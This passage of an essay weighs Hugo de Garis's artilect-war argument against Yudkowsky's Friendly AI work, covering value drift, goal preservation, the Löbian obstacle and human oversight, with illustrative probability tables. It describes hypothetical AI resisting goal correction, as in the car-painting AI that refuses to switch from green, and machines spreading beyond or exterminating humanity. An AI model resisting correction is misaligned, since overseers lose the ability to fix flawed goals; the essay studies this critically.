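This rule is too strong, because a ban could itself bring on the artilect war that de Garis predicts. Suppose enforcing the ban caused a war that killed 4 billion of 8 billion people, while building artilects avoided the war but carried a probability *p* of killing everyone. Counting only people now alive, the ban saves lives if

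8 billion × *p* > 4 billion

so *p* would have to be more than 50%. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. If that adds 80 billion lives to the loss, and the survivors of the war recover, the threshold falls to about 4.5%. The invented numbers settle nothing, but they show that the Terrans have to compare two dangers and cannot simply choose safety.

Nor would the ban necessarily last. De Garis thought the war might go through several rounds "until eventually the Cosmists win".

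The Terrans have a better argument for delay. Extinction would be permanent, while a decision to wait can be reversed if people later learn how to judge the risk. Deciding never to build artilects would be justified only if people could learn nothing useful by waiting. De Garis's doubts about prediction suggest that they couldn't, but he also wanted research to continue for decades before humanity decided.

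### Artilects that leave, and the wish to build them

People might also survive because the artilects left, as de Garis thought likely in 1990. He called the Earth a "provincial little planet" and noted that there were some trillion trillion other stars. The 2001 draft has two versions of this outcome. In one, people gradually get used to living with artilects, which then leave. De Garis found this plausible but "terribly risky", since the machines could turn on people at any moment before leaving. In the other, Cosmists flee into deep space and build artilects there, and the artilects leave the solar system. He said this "might just be the one that happens", but then decided the Terrans would probably catch the Cosmists first. He also warned that artilects that had left could come back.

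Instrumental convergence makes the idea that artilects might leave Earth less reassuring. De Garis imagined curiosity drawing them away, but Bostrom described a machine that sends out self-copying probes to gather resources, spreading its infrastructure in every direction from its home planet. Such a machine would reach other stars while keeping its hold on Earth. Removing a few people from one planet might not be worth the trouble, but that depends on the machine's goals.

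De Garis wanted artilects built, and he explained why with another comparison between humans and lower creatures. He imagined an alien who visited the Earth 3 billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. There would have been no plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis thought that would have been a tragedy, even though the larger creatures went on to eat vast numbers of bacteria. He argued that people are now in the bacteria's position and should not prevent whatever artilects would create.

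The orthogonality thesis is also a problem for this hope. Bostrom warned that nobody can assume a superintelligence will have scientific curiosity or a taste for refined culture. If an artilect spent its existence calculating pi, it would produce nothing like Beethoven's Ninth to weigh against the human deaths. De Garis answered that people are "too dumb to know" what artilects would produce. But then they cannot know that it would be worth having, and he would be asking them to risk extinction for a benefit as uncertain as their safety.

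## Does Friendly AI answer his argument?

In an August 2012 essay for the transhumanist *H+ Magazine*, de Garis used his argument to criticize people who were trying to make superintelligent machines safe. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. His main target was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit where Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI. De Garis thought it "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible" to suppose that an AI could stay friendly however often it modified itself, according to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012).

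In the passages that 33rd Square quotes, de Garis named the institute but not Yudkowsky. In another part of the essay, which a blog reprinted as *Human Limits?* (2012), he called transhumanists in general "childishly optimistic" for hoping to augment humanity when artilects would "drown" it.

The institute did not say it had solved the problem. That summer its director, Muehlhauser (2012), told supporters that Yudkowsky was planning a series of articles on "Open Problems in Friendly AI".

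### De Garis's five arguments

De Garis's first argument, which he called the tail wagging the dog, was that people are not clever enough to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) had already replied with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell from inspecting its program that it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. In the same way, the makers of an AI might know what it was trying to do without knowing what it would do. The reply is sound for Deep Blue because its programmers could state exactly what counts as a win, but nobody can yet state as precisely what counts as good for people.

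De Garis also repeated his argument that artilects would be too complex to predict. He expected them to be huge neural networks modelled on the brain, not conventional computers with predictable outputs. He argued that people could find out what such a machine would do only by running it, and if it proved unfriendly it would be too late. Today's neural networks run on conventional digital chips but are still hard to predict. The best reply is that the institute wanted to build a different kind of machine, with goals that its makers could read. De Garis also went too far in concluding that friendliness was impossible, because if a machine's behaviour is unpredictable, nobody can know in advance that it will be unfriendly.

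De Garis thought that builders would have to use evolutionary engineering, which would make artilects unpredictable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) agreed that evolution was unsafe but denied that it was necessary. A designer can test one part at a time and think before each change, whereas natural selection cannot try ten livers in one body and keep the best. Yudkowsky expected only very immature AIs to benefit from nearly blind mutation.

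Yudkowsky also doubted that evolution would automatically give a machine a survival instinct. If programmers selected AIs for winning at chess, he wrote, the winners would evolve an instinct for preserving pawns, because the games threaten pawns and not the AI's own memory. This is a good answer to de Garis's assumption that an artilect would protect itself, but the same contest would also remove any friendliness that did not help to win games. Developers adopted neither man's method. They use gradient descent instead of evolution, and the resulting networks lack the readable goals that Yudkowsky wanted.

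De Garis's argument about cosmic rays is the easiest to answer. He feared that these fast particles from space would damage molecular-scale circuits and so change a friendly artilect's goals. Cosmic rays do occasionally flip a bit in ordinary computers, and engineers deal with this by storing extra information. The simplest method is to keep three copies of each bit, compare them every hour and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the hour, independently of the others. The correction fails only if at least two copies flip:

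3 × (1/1,000,000)² = about 3 in a trillion

More copies would reduce the risk further. Designers would have to keep the copies far enough apart that one particle could not hit two of them, and protect the circuit that compares them. But error correction does not help if the artilect changes its goals through a deliberate but mistaken redesign.

De Garis's remaining argument was political. He predicted that Terran politicians would outlaw artilects whatever the institute said, so funding it was "pointless". 33rd Square called this his weakest argument and compared it to saying that nobody will ever clone a human being because the law forbids it. The comparison is a poor one because there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Yudkowsky had a better answer in 2001. A ban on cloning can succeed if cloning stays rare, but a ban on superintelligent AI has to stop everyone, because even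 one such machine could defeat its purpose. He argued that as computers became cheaper, AI would come within reach of uncooperative countries, then smaller groups, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement".

De Garis could hardly object, since he expected the Cosmists to win in the end. If a ban will eventually fail, people need to know how to make the machines safe. And even a permanent ban would not show that Friendly AI was technically impossible.

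### Why an AI might refuse to change its goals

Yudkowsky agreed with de Garis that built-in rules would fail. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," he wrote in 2001, and he called Asimov's unremovable laws "a pipe dream". If programmers restrain an AI that wants something different from what they want, they need a second restraint to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI itself must want to be friendly, so that it would help its makers find mistakes.

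Yudkowsky's answer to the problem of the missing judge is goal preservation, an agent's tendency to avoid changes to its goals. Before it modifies itself, the AI predicts what the modified version would do and judges those actions by its present goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee that people would die, even though the later Gandhi would be pleased with the change. Omohundro likewise expected almost all advanced systems to protect their goals from modification.

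But Gandhi knows what the pill does. If a pill meant to improve his memory also slightly weakened his sympathy for strangers, he might take it and never notice the second effect. The 2010 paper allows for this by predicting stable goals only if the AI "can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". Goal preservation can therefore prevent only those harmful changes that the machine recognises.

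Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to repair many such mistakes. If someone replaced its fast sorting program with a slow one, the AI would eventually notice and switch back. He thought it would restore damaged parts of its friendliness in the same way, as long as its core desire to be friendly survived. The comparison is imperfect because an AI can time a sorting program whatever its values are, but it has to use its values to judge whether they have gone wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some of this circularity might be unavoidable.

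### Preserving the wrong goal

Goal preservation also makes a bad goal hard to correct. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the institute's theory, describes an AI in a car factory whose highest goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists because it predicts that its future self would paint cars red, which is a failure by its present goal.

The proposed remedy is to make the AI uncertain about its goals. It should treat "paint cars green" as its best guess about what its makers want, based on what they told it. If they later ask for red, that is evidence that the guess was wrong or out of date, so the AI has a reason to accept the correction. The programmers have to build in this uncertainty early, because an AI already certain about green will also resist being made uncertain.

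*What is Friendly AI?* estimated that making an AI friendly would take little effort compared with building it. That was too optimistic for the neural networks that developers went on to build. Developers can train a model to accept corrections, but they cannot yet confirm from its weights that it treats its goals as provisional.

### How quickly would friendliness wear away?

By 2008 Yudkowsky expected something close to what de Garis feared, unless researchers took extraordinary care. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a default case in which researchers with "shallow insights" build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable but may also cause value drift, an unintended change in its goals. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, which then "freeze (forever)". By that time they may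 no longer include any concern for people.

Yudkowsky wanted the guarantee to be in place from the start and to hold through a billion successive changes. It would cover how the AI chooses its actions, not their results. He did not think testing alone could show that programmers had given an AI the right values.

An invented example shows how much depends on the risk of each change. Suppose an AI starts out friendly, and each change has an independent 0.1% chance of permanently spoiling its friendliness. It then has a 99.9% chance of surviving one change, and its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is

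0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 37%

After 10,000 changes, the chance that the AI is still friendly is only 0.0045%. If the AI instead gets better at checking its own work, so that the risk at the *n*th change is 0.1%/*n*², the risk falls from 0.1% at the first change to 0.001% at the tenth and 0.00001% at the hundredth. Even if the changes never stop, these risks add up to only about 0.16%, so the AI has about a 99.8% chance of staying friendly indefinitely. The table also gives a case in between, where the risk falls more slowly.

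| Risk at the *n*th change | Still friendly after 1,000 changes | After 10,000 | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 37% | 0.0045% | practically 0% |
| 0.1%/*n* | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.1%/*n*² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If the risk falls as 0.1%/*n*, the AI will almost certainly lose its friendliness eventually, but probably only after far more than a billion changes. A constant risk would have to be no more than about one in 100 billion per change to give the AI a 99% chance of staying friendly through a billion changes.

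De Garis's argument suggests that the risk stays roughly constant or grows, since he expected artilects to become too complex to understand themselves. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI built on the right principles would become better at judging its changes as it became more intelligent. Both are possible, because a more intelligent AI would be better at checking its changes but would also have a more complex system to check. The example leaves out repairs, which would strengthen Yudkowsky's case. It also treats the risks as independent, but a change that damaged the AI's ability to check later ones could lead to several failures.

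### Can a machine prove that its successor is safe?

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that works the same way, the agent has to trust the successor's proofs in general, because it cannot foresee every action the successor will take.

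By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons from such axioms therefore cannot justify trusting a successor that uses the same ones. It could build a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would face the same problem and have to give its own successor still weaker ones.

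Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle, some of which use probabilities instead of strict proofs. They have not found a general method for a realistic agent, which has limited time to think and is uncertain about the world. Such a method also would not supply the right goal. However, the theorem does not show that goals must drift. People trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and this usually works well enough.

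As early as 2001, Yudkowsky wrote near the end of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that "the risk cannot be eliminated", and that an AI might meet philosophical problems its makers could no more anticipate than a dog could anticipate a stock exchange. His standard was that no other strategy should do better. He therefore agreed with de Garis's narrow claim that nobody can guarantee safety, but they disagreed about whether careful design could make the risk small enough to be worth taking.

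### Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy now

Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the renamed Singularity Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say that because developers now "grow" an AI by training it, good behaviour in training does not show what the AI would pursue once it was far more powerful.

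This goes further than de Garis, who said only that nobody could rule out extermination. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the problem is unsolvable in principle. They think solving it would take much more time and a much deeper understanding of AI, and they call for an international halt to gain that time. Yudkowsky has therefore moved towards the Terran policy he dismissed in 2001, when he could see no possible way to stop everyone from developing AI.

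Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is closer to de Garis, though he once had more hope of a technical solution. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) rejected attempts to constrain an AI's behaviour and proposed a new science of building AIs around what people value. He now describes the control of advanced AI as an "impossibility result". On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared such control to a perpetual motion machine. He said safety researchers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however much the AI improved itself and even if hackers or malicious users interfered with it.

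The comparison with a perpetual motion machine is too strong. Conservation of energy rules out such a machine, but no known law sets a minimum risk for every change to an AI. As the table shows, a risk that never reaches zero can still add up to very little if it falls quickly enough. Yampolskiy is right that attackers make keeping the total risk low harder, because they can keep looking for new weaknesses after the AI's own development has stabilized. His reasoning is a good argument against promising perfect safety, but it does not show that failure is inevitable.

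The Lifeboat Foundation posted Yampolskiy's interview with de Garis in June 2026. According to the foundation's description, de Garis was impressed by current AI systems and treated them almost as intellectual companions. He still doubted that people could guarantee long-term control over machines that repeatedly improve themselves.

### Taught values and human oversight

Anthropic tries to teach its models good values but doesn't rely on those values alone. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the document mostly gives reasons for behaving in certain ways, with firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. Giving reasons is close to Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should want to be friendly and understand why.

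When Claude's aims conflict, however, it should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic wants this because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If a model accepts oversight, people can correct a bad goal, as the factory needed to do with its green cars. But Anthropic also has to teach the acceptance of oversight through training, so that could fail too. The constitution is not the kind of guarantee Yudkowsky wanted in 2008, and it would not satisfy de Garis.

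Oversight also takes time. Even if people still chose each new model's goals, models might do more of the work of building and testing their successors. A flaw that one model failed to detect could then pass into the next, and researchers would have less time to find it.
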